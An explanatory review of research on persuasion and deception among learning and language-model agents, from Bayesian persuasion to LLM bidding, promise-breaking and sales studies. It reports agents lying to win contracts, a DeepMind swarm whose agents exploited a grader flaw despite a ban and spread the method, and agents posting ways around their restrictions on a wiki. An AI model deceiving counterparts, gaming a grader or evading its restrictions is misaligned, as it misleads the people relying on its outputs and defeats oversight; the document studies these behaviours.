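In the standard example, a professor writes letters about students to an employer. One student in three is strong, and only the professor knows which. The employer earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one and gets 0 for hiring nobody, so it hires a student who is at least as likely to be strong as weak. The professor earns 1 for every student hired.

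A professor free to write anything would recommend everyone, and the employer would ignore the letters. Suppose instead the professor must announce a recommendation policy beforehand and keep to it.

| Students the professor recommends | Professor's average reward | Employer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strong | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The strong and a quarter of the weak | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The strong and half of the weak | 2/3 | 0 |
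| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

When the professor also recommends half of the weak students, a recommended student is as likely to be strong as weak, which is just enough for the employer to hire. This assumes that the employer hires when indifferent, so a real professor would recommend slightly fewer weak students. No policy can get more students hired, because the employer's beliefs that students are strong must average out to the true share, 1/3, and it hires only when its belief is at least 1/2. It can therefore hire at most two-thirds of the students. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants despite knowing that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

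The professor's letters are informative, since a recommendation raises the probability that a student is strong from 1/3 to 1/2. They are not deceptive in the sense used here, because the employer knows the policy and its belief is correct, even though half of the recommended students are weak. They are not manipulation either, because the employer does no worse than it would without letters, though it also does no better. As in the circular game, the total does not show this lack of benefit, since it is 2/3 under each of the first three policies.

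### Training a sender that is worth heeding

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) adapts this theory to agents that learn. In its Markov signalling games, the sender sees the whole state at every step, while the receiver sees only part of it. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts, and the action changes the state and determines both agents' rewards. Sending a message carries no penalty.

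To keep the receiver from learning to ignore the channel early in training, Lin and colleagues used an obedience constraint, which requires that following a message pays the receiver. In its classic form, a message recommends an action a, and for every alternative a′

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [r(s, a) − r(s, a′)] ≥ 0

Here P(s) is the probability of state s, φ(a | s) is the probability that the sender recommends a in that state, and r is the receiver's reward. If the professor recommends every strong student and a share q of the weak ones, the left side for "hire" is 1/3 − 2q/3, so q can't exceed 1/2.

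A learning receiver may give up on recommendations after a few bad ones. Lin and colleagues therefore let messages describe the state instead, and compared how the receiver fares acting on the actual message with how it would fare acting on a different one. As an added constraint, if the actual message leaves the receiver worse off, the sender loses reward during training equal to the shortfall times a weight λ.

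They also changed how the sender learns. Their signalling gradient adjusts the sender's network in the direction

g = E[ W · (∇ log φ(σ | s) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ)) ]

where σ is the message, π(a | o, σ) is the probability that the receiver takes action a given its observation o and the message, and W is the sender's expected reward from that action. The first term makes messages more likely if good results follow them. The second changes messages so that the receiver becomes more likely to act in the sender's favour. It closely resembles the rule that taught Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent to mislead its team, and only the obedience constraint protects the receiver. Lin and colleagues consider ordinary learning biased because it lacks the second term. But with the receiver's network held fixed, ordinary learning also points in the right direction on average, so the second term more likely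 helps by giving the sender more detailed feedback.

In the letter game, the professor reached its best outcome with the constraint, but without it the professor and employer ended up with no useful communication. Both results held whether or not the professor used the signalling gradient. An earlier method called DIAL, which trains the sender on feedback about the receiver's reward, produced honest letters.

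The second test was a navigation task on grids of 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 cells. The receiver is rewarded for collecting green apples but sees at most its own position. The sender sees everything and is rewarded when the receiver collects red ones. Here the signalling gradient mattered too, since each move affects later ones. The sender earned less when the receiver could also see the green apple.

Lin and colleagues could make the professor more honest by demanding that its messages benefit the employer by at least a margin ε. As a simplified illustration, if following recommendations had to earn the employer ε per student, the professor could recommend at most (1 − 3ε)/2 of the weak students. That is half of them with no margin and 27.5 per cent with a margin of 0.15. The researchers measured honesty as the difference between the probabilities of sending a given message for strong and for weak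 students, which is 0.5 under the professor's best policy and 1 under full honesty. It rose with both the margin and the weight λ, and levelled off once ε reached about 0.15 and λ about 3.75, where the professor was very honest. (They applied the margin to all the message comparisons together and estimated these from samples, so the illustration needn't match their figures.)

A designer can use a margin to decide how the two sides share the benefit. A selfish sender would have little reason to choose a large margin.

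### How often to inform

Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, studied senders that choose their own policy but must keep to it for a whole episode. The sender announces a probability p. With probability p, it recommends the action that is best for the receiver, and otherwise the action that is best for itself. The lowest p that makes the advice worth having is

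p = (U − B) / (A − B)

where U is what the receiver earns alone, A is what it earns from advice chosen for its benefit, and B is what it earns from advice chosen for the sender's. In the letter game, these are 0, 1/3 and −1/3, so p is 1/2. A receiver that does better alone can demand more honesty.

Over 200,000 letters, the professor learned two policies. One was to recommend every strong student and 45 per cent of the weak ones. The other was to recommend no strong students and 55 per cent of the weak ones. These are the same policy with the labels swapped, since the employer can hire the students who are not recommended. The professor's average reward was 0.54 and the employer's was 0.06.

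The researchers then used a 10-by-10 grid with apples and diamonds. The receiver wants only apples. The sender's reward is cos θ for each apple and sin θ for each diamond. At a θ of 0 degrees, the two have identical interests; at 90 degrees, the sender wants only diamonds; and at 180 degrees, the sender loses whenever the receiver gains. The receiver sees either about 10 per cent of the grid, where it earns −20.8 on its own, or about 50 per cent, where it earns 11.7. The last two columns of the table give the results when the sender could also charge for its advice.

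| Receiver sees | Angle θ | Receiver, free advice | Sender, free advice | Receiver, paid advice | Sender, paid advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 6.3 | 78.5 |
| 10% | 45 | 33.2 | 49.5 | 5.5 | 69.3 |
| 10% | 90 | −6.3 | 47.7 | −3.4 | 34.8 |
| 10% | 180 | −6.2 | −35.4 | −8.4 | −33.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 20.1 | 81.0 |
| 50% | 45 | 46.6 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| 50% | 90 | 35.3 | −3.4 | 20.2 | 6.5 |
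| 50% | 180 | 31.8 | −74.8 | 11.3 | −55.0 |

When the receiver saw little, the sender typically set p to zero and gave only advice that served its own interests. As the angle grew from 0 to 90 degrees, the sender's reward from free advice barely fell, while the receiver lost almost everything it had gained from apples. When the receiver had the wider view, it kept most of its reward, and the conflict reduced the sender's reward instead.

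Even the fully opposed sender appears to help the receiver, partly because the receiver searched so poorly alone, moving at random whenever it saw no apple. In a further test with a more systematic searcher, the narrow-view receiver earned −11.1 alone and −9.5 with free advice from an opposed sender, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

### Paying for better advice

The sender proposes both p and a share c of the receiver's reward that it will take in return for advice. If the receiver refuses, it gets no advice in that episode. A large enough share gives the sender a reason to inform the receiver, because the sender now gains from the receiver's apples. In this respect, the contract works like a partly shared reward, except that the sender's share is deducted from the receiver's reward.

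The share has to exceed what the sender gives up by advising in the receiver's interest, divided by what the receiver gains. In the letter game, both amounts are 2/3, so the share would have to exceed the employer's entire reward. As expected, contracts changed little in this game. The professor's average reward rose from 0.54 to 0.55, and the employer's fell from 0.06 to 0.02.

On the grid, contracts often made the advice more useful but lowered the receiver's reward. At 45 degrees with the narrow view, the receiver collected 59 apples per episode instead of 53, but its reward fell from 33.2 to 5.5. Even a sender with identical interests learned to demand reward in exchange for advice, although it had every reason to give honest advice without any.

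Sreenivas and Larson emphasize that contracts generally helped the sender. An exception was at 90 degrees with the narrow view, where the sender earned 34.8 with contracts and 47.7 without. It could have proposed to charge nothing, so it probably hadn't learned the best contract. Payments cancel out in the sum of the two agents' rewards, which was lower with contracts in all 12 tested combinations of angle and view. Receivers may have turned down some offers that came with good advice but required a high payment.

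### Where commitment comes from

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, divide commitment into three parts. The sender chooses a policy before seeing the state, describes the policy truthfully to the receiver, and then follows it. Sreenivas and Larson's simulation guaranteed all three and also enforced the contracts.

Outside a simulation, some institution has to bind the sender to its policy. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to US law, which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and to schools that fix a grading policy in advance. Medical journals require researchers to register a trial before they enrol anyone, so that later changes to the design are visible. Contracts and reputation can also bind a sender.

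Reputation requires receivers to share what they learn. Without reputation, as Lin, Li and colleagues note, a sender can announce a respectable policy and use an exploitative one. They say that their method removes the need to assume commitment, because the agents interact repeatedly. But the penalty for breaking the obedience constraint also helps remove that need, because it restrains the professor's policy during training and the trained network continues to follow that policy.

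*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that fits this reading. Language models played the professor and the employer, and the researchers searched for the instructions that served each best. They represented commitment by showing the employer the key parts of the professor's instructions. Hiding these parts had little effect on how often the professor lied, but removing the obedience penalty had a large one.

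### When the sender can quietly change its policy

If the professor secretly starts to recommend everyone, an employer that keeps hiring recommended students loses 1/3 per student on average, while the professor's reward rises from 2/3 to 1. Whether the employer can prevent this manipulation depends on what it can check.

The employer may be able to count the letters. Lin and Liu (2024), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a policy credible if the sender can't profit by secretly reassigning messages while keeping the frequency of each the same. Every policy passes this test when the sender's reward doesn't depend on the state. The professor's policy passes because two-thirds of the students get jobs whichever ones it recommends. But the professor has no reason to recommend the right ones, and if it picked them at random, the employer would lose an average of 2/9 per student by hiring those it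 recommended. The test is harder to pass for a seller who knows which goods are bad and would gain by attaching the good reports to them. Lin and Liu find that the seller in that kind of market can't credibly disclose any useful information.

A sender might instead rerun a test and report only the best result. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the state can still achieve the full-commitment outcome this way with a suitable test. Suppose strong students always pass and the professor can test each student five times. If a weak student has a 13 per cent chance of passing each attempt, about half of the weak students pass at least once, as in the professor's best policy. This works only if the employer knows the number of attempts. With ten attempts, three-quarters of the weak students would pass at least once, and the employer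 would lose money by hiring everyone who passed.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Certified Learning and Equilibrium Implementation under Opaque Partial Commitment*, consider a sender that is bound to its policy only some of the time, and a receiver that doesn't know when. Suppose the professor must follow the official policy for 80 per cent of students and recommends all of the other 20 per cent. If the official policy is to recommend 37.5 per cent of weak students, the professor ends up recommending half of them. If the professor is free to ignore the policy more than half the time, the letters aren't worth following even when the official policy is fully honest.

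In Zhang and Li's scheme, a trusted certifier publishes a sample of the sender's recommendations alongside the true states. The receiver checks whether following them would have benefited it, and doesn't need to work out which messages were bound. The sender must have no influence over the sample. It must also behave the same way afterwards, because an agent that advised honestly only during the test would defeat the scheme.

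Receivers can also learn from their own results. Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, proved that a sender without any commitment can earn nearly the full-commitment reward from a no-regret receiver by keeping its policy fixed for long enough. But a sender can exploit some no-regret receivers by changing its policy over time. For example, suppose an employer hires recommended students as long as its running total from doing so is positive. A professor could be honest about 1,000 students and then recommend everyone, and the employer would keep hiring for roughly another 1,000 students. The professor still averages only 2/3 in this game, but Lin and Chen construct another game in which changing policy earns the sender significantly more than commitment would.

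They also proved that a stricter kind of learner, one with no swap regret, prevents this. Such a learner could not have done much better by consistently replacing one of its actions with another whenever it received a particular message. Against this receiver, the sender's long-run average reward can exceed the full-commitment reward by at most a vanishing amount, even if the sender knows the learning algorithm. The professor can still take the whole benefit under this limit.

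To get a share, the employer must be willing to refuse letters that are barely worth following. *Information Bargaining* compares persuasion to an ultimatum, where the professor's advantage comes largely from making the first offer. If the employer could commit first to hiring nobody unless the letters were fully honest, the professor would do best to comply, because a payoff of 1/3 is better than nothing. Li and colleagues saw something similar when language models played repeatedly and the employer could see the history. The professor tended to be honest at first, then found that lying worked better, and lied less after the employer retaliated.

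## Language-model agents that compete, promise and lie

Language-model agents start with a human language, so they skip the slow process of building a code, and a partner can understand "I can deliver in 14 days" from the start. Their lies are also easier to find, because a researcher can compare what an agent writes with the facts available to it or with what it does next. Blumenkamp and Prorok, by contrast, had to train an interpreter network before they could tell that their selfish agent was sending false maps.

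Both comparisons can mislead, because a false statement may be an honest error and an agent that breaks a promise may have changed its mind. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) deals with honest errors by testing what a model knows before testing what it says. The model plays a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not pay. In one case, the customer is entitled to a refund to their card. The researchers first show the model the policy and the customer's record and ask, with no customer or business pressure present, whether the customer is entitled to the refund. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model answered this question correctly.

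The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. The first contains no conflicting incentive. The second adds a private business goal that favours refusing the refund but doesn't mention lying, and the third orders the model to deny that the customer is entitled to the refund and invent a reason. Among 18 models, some rarely lied when given only the business goal, while others did so in several of the eight industries tested. Most of the models lied much more often when directly ordered to. Whether a model lies on command is therefore a poor guide to whether it will lie when it only has a goal that lying would serve.

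### Bids that the client could not check

Researchers can also write the facts themselves. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a "Bidding Arena" of 50 invented business deals, in which two agents compete for each contract. In one deal, a client wants an online clothes shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder, a junior developer, would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other, a senior developer, needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Each bidder knows its own abilities, and the client sees only what the bidders write. A completely truthful bid therefore has to admit that it would miss the deadline or exceed the budget.

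An auditor that knew the private facts then counted the false claims. The instructions for the six models either explicitly allowed them to misrepresent themselves or did not mention deception. After a session, each agent reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions once. Its network weights did not change. The table shows the results before and after this revision, when the agents were free to draw their own conclusions.

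| Model | Sessions with a lie, lying allowed | Sessions won, lying allowed | Sessions with a lie, lying not mentioned | Sessions won, lying not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 94% → 98% | 12% → 56% | 88% → 94% | 8% → 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% → 94% | 4% → 24% | 84% → 92% | 4% → 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 94% → 96% | 0% → 30% | 88% → 92% | 2% → 32% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 96% | 8% → 46% | 94% → 98% | 6% → 48% |
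| Grok-4 | 90% → 90% | 10% → 42% | 86% → 90% | 10% → 40% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 94% → 98% | 6% → 46% | 90% → 96% | 4% → 36% |

The agents in Ying and colleagues' study lied in at least 84 per cent of sessions before they had revised anything, so the rate had little room to rise. It changed by between −2 and 8 percentage points, while the share of sessions won rose by 16 to 44 points. Qwen's win rate rose from 0.12 to 0.56 although its average number of false claims per session fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception, but the study can't show whether the agents learned to tell more convincing lies or simply to write better bids.

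Some of the study's figures are also hard to interpret. Two bidders competing for one contract should win half the time on average, but before revision no model won more than 12 per cent of sessions in either role. When each bidder makes only one statement, the share of an agent's turns that contained a lie should equal the share of sessions with a lie, but for Qwen the two figures are 0.70 and 0.94.

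In a smaller test with three models and ten deals, the researchers added advice before the revision. One version encouraged deception, and the other told the agents not to lie, because "being caught will ruin your reputation". With the honest advice, Gemini won every session, and the agents lied in only about 40 per cent of their turns. But Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after revision without advice. Ying and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that honest agents need more elaborate rhetoric, but they define this measure as a count of lies. By that definition, the advice concentrated the lying in fewer turns and did not make the agents honest.

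The study also tested whether instructions revised in one deal worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen each won all nine with the deceptive advice, and Qwen won six with the honest advice. This test is the main evidence for the claim that deception transfers better than honesty, and Qwen's results differed by three deals.

The arena rewarded bidders only for winning. The client never found out whether the shop opened on time, and no bidder had a reputation to lose, whatever the advice said. The client also had to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, which favours a bidder that promises everything. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. Two human experts who checked 50 sessions chose the same winner as the client 96 per cent of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor about which turns were deceptive. Their agreement makes the lie counts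 more credible, but the experts read the same bids and could not verify them either. A client who could ask for references, or who had hired one of the bidders before, might have chosen differently.

### Announcements compared with actions

In other games, agents announce their next actions, and researchers check whether they do what they said. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, from June 2026, used 20 copies of a small OpenAI model, each in charge of a territory with industry and weapons. Both wore down a biosphere that all the agents depended on. Each turn, an agent told its neighbours whether it would attack next turn, and whom.

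These declarations were false 44 per cent of the time when agents had no permission to lie and 65 per cent of the time when they had it. Most false declarations were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack and then did nothing, or diversions, in which it named one target and attacked another. Permission doubled the share of diversions from 17 to 34 per cent. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4 to 2 per cent of declarations. A record of each neighbour's past truthfulness made these betrayals even rarer but barely changed the overall rate of false declarations.

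The 44 per cent figure probably overstates the lying. Agents declared their plans a full turn ahead and then saw their neighbours' new strength before acting, so some false declarations may have been sincere plans that no longer made sense. Even unreliable declarations seemed to help the group, as 40 per cent of runs ended in ecological collapse without them and 7 per cent with them. But each agent's chance of surviving fell from 65 to 35 per cent, because the declarations did not reduce the fighting.

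Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tried to separate lies from changes of mind by recording each agent's private plan before its public announcement. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of six different games. In each round, an agent wrote down what it intended to do, made a public announcement, read the others' announcements and then acted. The researchers counted a broken promise as premeditated if the agent's plan differed from its announcement and the agent followed the plan.

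How often a model broke its promises depended mostly on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7 per cent of the time in one game and 15.3 per cent in another. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0 to 61.9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick from 10.2 to 98.6 per cent. Where models broke promises most often, the private plan already included the breach in more than 90 per cent of cases. The planning prompt may have encouraged this by asking the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, although it did not ask the agent to lie.

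The diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a restaurant bill equally, gives the most revealing results. Each diner does better by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others order. But if all of them do so, they earn 2.00 each, compared with 3.00 if all order the cheap one. A group of five Llama agents broke its announcements 98.4 per cent of the time but still earned 2.99 each, because the agents announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. No agent profited from these false messages at another's expense. In mixed groups of GPT and Claude agents, about 90 per cent of announcements were at first false promises to order the cheap meal. By the fourth round, all the agents were truthfully announcing the expensive meal, but they still earned only 2.00 each.

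Mixing models also left Llama worse off than the others. It tended to order the cheap meal when the others announced it, as if an announcement were a commitment, while GPT and Claude treated announcements as non-binding. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The gap lasted all ten rounds, even though after each round the agents saw who had kept their word and rated how much they trusted each other. Kondylidis and colleagues found that agents could misunderstand each other's invented signals without noticing. Here the agents shared a language but still disagreed about whether announcements were binding.

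### Half a bit of honesty

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured how much an agent's messages reveal about its next move. Two copies of a 12-billion-parameter model, Gemma 3, played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. One chosen action in ten was flipped by the experimenters at random, so a defection could be an accident, and each agent could send its partner one sentence per round. The measure is

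I = H(next action | last actions) − H(next action | last actions, message)

where H is entropy in bits, and "last actions" are those that both players have just seen. With two possible actions, the most a message can carry is 1 bit. Private instructions gave each agent a persona. Messages from benevolent agents carried 0.50 bits and those from neutral agents, which simply wanted to maximize their payoff, 0.49. Messages from agents with orders to deceive carried 0.02.

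This measures how informative messages are, not how honest they are. If an agent cooperates in a random half of all rounds and always announces its next move truthfully, each message carries 1 bit. If it always announces the opposite, each message still carries 1 bit, because a partner could learn to reverse it. If it promises to cooperate every time, its messages carry no information. The deceptive agents came close to the last case, since they promised cooperation in most of their messages whatever they did. They also defected so regularly that a message could add little to what a partner could already predict. The evidence of lying comes from a separate count, in which deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents 1.1 per cent and benevolent agents none.

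Honest messages were useful because agents sometimes defected by random error and could then explain the mistake. With honest messages, the probability that neutral agents returned to cooperation after both players had defected rose from 0.09 to 0.22. Partners soon stopped cooperating with a deceiver, and both sides did badly.

That protection disappeared in a second game with four players. In each round, an agent either harvests apples or cleans up the pollution that stops apples from growing. Cleaning earns the agent nothing but benefits everyone who harvests. The table shows average rewards per round for one deceptive agent and the other three agents.

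| Companions | Messages | Deceptive agent | Each companion | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 | 10.18 |
| Benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 | 11.27 |
| Neutral | No | 3.92 | 2.03 | 10.01 |
| Neutral | Yes | 7.87 | 1.21 | 11.50 |

The deceptive agent claimed to be cleaning in 43 per cent of the rounds in which it harvested. Its companions cleaned more often than they did without messages and ended up with less, so this was manipulation. The group's total still rose, which hid the harm, as the summed losses could in the circular game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a liar by refusing to cooperate with it, but here companions that stopped cleaning would have hurt each other as much as they hurt the liar.

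Shi and colleagues could identify most lies from the agents' plans, but when Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave a classifier the deceptive agents' private reasoning, it did no better than chance at telling which promises the agents meant to break. A classifier given the network's internal activity separated those promises from the sincere ones perfectly. This is weaker evidence of a hidden intention to deceive than the perfect score suggests. Only 25 of the 1,261 promises in the comparison were sincere, and the researchers recorded the activity as the agent stated its chosen action, so the classifier may simply have detected the choice.

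### Vague talk in Among Us

The agents in the Bidding Arena told outright lies about prices and dates. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found a very different style in 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, the game in which Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates to find the imposter. Milkowski and Weninger did not train their agents. They put copies of Llama 3.2 in groups of four to eight with varying numbers of imposters, told each copy its role and the rules, and recorded what the agents said in meetings.

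Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks by type. It classed 91.2 per cent as equivocation, meaning vague or noncommittal talk that misleads without being strictly false. An example is an imposter saying that it was near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. Only 2.2 per cent were false statements, and 0.7 per cent concealed a relevant fact. The rest were unclassifiable. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training penalizes outright falsehoods but not vagueness, which it may even reward. They did not compare models with different training to test this.

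Deception rarely improved an agent's chances. No type of deception predicted who won, and the number of imposters mattered far more than anything the agents said. Equivocation increased with the number of players voted out, which the researchers interpret as a response to suspicion, but longer games would produce the same pattern because they leave time for more votes and more talk. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no killings to hide, so the category may include much ordinary vagueness. The finding that deception rarely helped may therefore mean only that this model was bad at it, or that the classifier counted remarks that weren't meant to deceive anyone.

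### How cheating spread through a swarm of mathematicians

The experimenters in the games so far expected some agents to lie, but a Google DeepMind experiment in 2026 was meant to study collaboration. As Clark recounts in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved, and an automatic grader checked their proofs. The agents could write on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library, which received a copy of every solution the grader accepted. Their instructions prohibited any attempt to get around the grader, with "zero credit" as the penalty.

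After 57 minutes, the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw that made the grader accept fake proofs. Once the grader approved the result, it went into the library, where other agents could copy the method, and some later passed it on in private messages. Within 27 minutes, the grader had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved.

The DeepMind researchers sorted the agents into four groups:

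- 9 per cent used the flaw in spite of the ban.
- 5 per cent hesitated at first and then joined in.
- 24 per cent refused and objected.
- 62 per cent never noticed, because the problems ran out so quickly.

The rules gave agents a strong reason to join in the cheating. Their instructions told them to collaborate, but a problem left the pool as soon as one agent had an accepted solution, so an agent could spend a long time on a genuine proof and lose the credit to a rival that had cheated in a fraction of the time. The library also showed that cheats were being accepted, and some agents concluded that the threat of zero credit was a bluff. They were right, because the flaw was in the grader that was supposed to catch cheating. In the earlier formula for fines, the penalty was large but the probability of detection was close to zero.

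The objectors used the same channels. One warned others privately, filed formal complaints and announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organizers restored order. Another protested on the public board. Several objectors and some of the agents that had cheated proposed repairs to the grader. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody read the complaints while the experiment ran, and the agents had no way to challenge a solution, remove it from the library or penalize whoever submitted it.

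The agents that spread the method gave each other accurate, useful information, so by the tests in earlier sections their communication was informative, honest and beneficial to both sides. The false claim was in the submissions, which presented something as a proof that wasn't one to the grader and the people relying on it. Better communication between agents helps a designer only if the agents are pursuing what the designer wants.

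The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* notes that the work is a case study, not a benchmark. The work describes one swarm whose agents could see what others had done, so 14 per cent is not an estimate of how often such agents cheat. The figure might have been zero if the first agent had missed the flaw.

Removing the channels might not have prevented this. Clark also describes a June 2026 incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and were supposed only to read the web, found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions.

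### Lies from instructions and lies from training

Almost none of the lying in these studies came from a reward. The models' weights did not change while they played, so the behaviour came from their instructions and from what they had learned before the experiment. Sometimes the instructions included an explicit direction to deceive, as with the deceptive persona in the prisoner's dilemma. More often they only set a goal, such as winning the contract, and the model had already learned how bidders or imposters tend to talk. Revision in the Bidding Arena is an intermediate case, because the agents learned from results but stored the lesson as text, which a designer could remove by restoring the old instructions.

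Lying learned through reward is harder to undo because it changes the model itself. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators, which predate large language models, learned their tactics partly through reward, as did the more recent models trained to play the Minion in Werewolf. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for the same effect in a commercial setting. They had two models with 8 billion parameters write pairs of sales pitches for real products, asked 20 simulated customers which they preferred, and trained each model on the winning pitches. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the models to stay truthful, but the training signal depended only on the customers' choices.

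| Model | Training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresented the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |

El and Zou summarize this as a 6.3 per cent increase in sales and a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different rows of the table, the third and the fourth. The 14 per cent rise is also relative to a low starting point, and amounts to about three more misleading pitches across the 1,024 test products. Qwen's misrepresentation rose the most even though its pitches hardly sold better, which is odd if customers were rewarding the lies.

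The effect was larger in a test with social media posts, where Qwen's rate of disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent as its posts became more popular. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its rate fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. Training on an audience's approval can therefore teach a model to lie, but doesn't always. In the customer-service study, too, fine-tuning on rewards that favoured the company did not measurably increase lying, while fine-tuning for honesty significantly reduced it.

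A reward can also target the false beliefs themselves. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models hold conversations, such as one between a house seller and a buyer. After each of the seller's remarks, another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, and the researchers measured how far these were from the truth. An older measure recorded only how much the buyer's beliefs had changed, so, like a reward for influence, it counted a correction the same as a lie. The new measure agreed with human judgements of deception better than any alternative they tested.

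Models with ordinary goals were deceptive in about 26 per cent of their turns. Abdulhai and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward that penalized deception over a whole conversation, and report 77.6 per cent less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. The comparison is with other models, so it doesn't show how much the training changed this one. The model was also trained as a seller with a buyer that was naive by design and believed nearly everything the seller said. It learned not to mislead a buyer who believes it, which is the case that matters most for safety, but its honesty towards a buyer that doubts it or lies back remains untested.

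## Changing the agents' goals compared with adding constraints

Suppose a sender gains 3 by lying and the receiver loses 5 by believing the lie. A designer who wants truthful messages can penalize the sender for lying or change the sender's reward to include the receiver's loss.

If the designer detects a lie with probability p and then imposes a fine F, the expected fine for each lie is pF, which cancels the sender's gain of 3 when pF is at least 3. A fine of 15 is just enough if the designer detects one lie in five, since 0.2 × 15 = 3. If the designer detects only one in ten, the expected fine is 1.5, and the sender still gains 1.5 by lying. The same calculation explains the threshold for false bids in the electricity auction and why the ban on cheating failed in the swarm of mathematicians.

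The designer can instead change the sender's goal by adding a share β of the receiver's reward to the sender's own. A lie then changes the sender's reward by 3 − 5β, so the sender no longer gains by lying once β reaches 0.6. Nobody has to detect the lie, because the receiver's loss itself lowers the sender's reward.

### How much sharing is enough

A designer who trains both agents can write the shared reward into the training program, but agents with different owners have no common designer to do this. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, point out that self-interested agents may have no reason to adopt a built-in concern for others. They propose a binding contract under which each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and gives the rest away.

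With two agents, the sender then gains 3s from the lie and loses 5(1 − s), so it has no incentive to lie if s is at most 5/8, which means each agent must give away at least 37.5 per cent of its reward. In the researchers' version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating, so players can keep up to three-quarters of their reward.

Larger groups need more sharing if each agent divides what it gives away equally among the others. In a group of seven, only a sixth of what the receiver gives away would reach the sender, so each agent would have to give away 78 per cent. But if the agents form a ring in which each informs only the next, and each gives only to the agent that informs it, 37.5 per cent is enough for any number of agents.

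Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured such thresholds in learning agents in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. In versions of the two apple-collecting games described earlier, they started with seven agents that had learned to act selfishly and gradually increased the amount of sharing. The table shows the group's total reward.

| Share of own reward that each agent kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
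|---|---|---|
| 33% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 524 | 4,289 |

The best results came at 29 per cent in one game and 25 per cent in the other, which gives each other agent's reward 0.4 or 0.5 times the weight of one's own. Sharing more brought no further gain. In separate runs, agents did better at these levels than with full sharing, possibly because a fully shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions contributed. The games involved picking apples and cleaning a river, not sending messages, and there were only five runs at each level. Still, the results suggest that the agents in the bargaining experiment may have needed less than equal weights.

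### Harm that the reward does not register

Sharing rewards does not prevent a lie when the sender gains more from it than the receiver loses. If the sender gains 6 and the receiver loses 5, a sender that values the receiver's reward as much as its own still has reason to lie, because the lie increases the sum of their rewards by 1. A designer who objects to such lies needs to give the sender another reason to avoid them.

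It also fails if the reward misses part of the harm. Suppose the receiver loses 5 but the designer measures a loss of only 2.5. The share must then reach 1.2, so the sender would have to give the receiver's measured reward more weight than its own. If the designer trusted the measurement and chose 0.6, the sender would still gain 1.5 from every lie.

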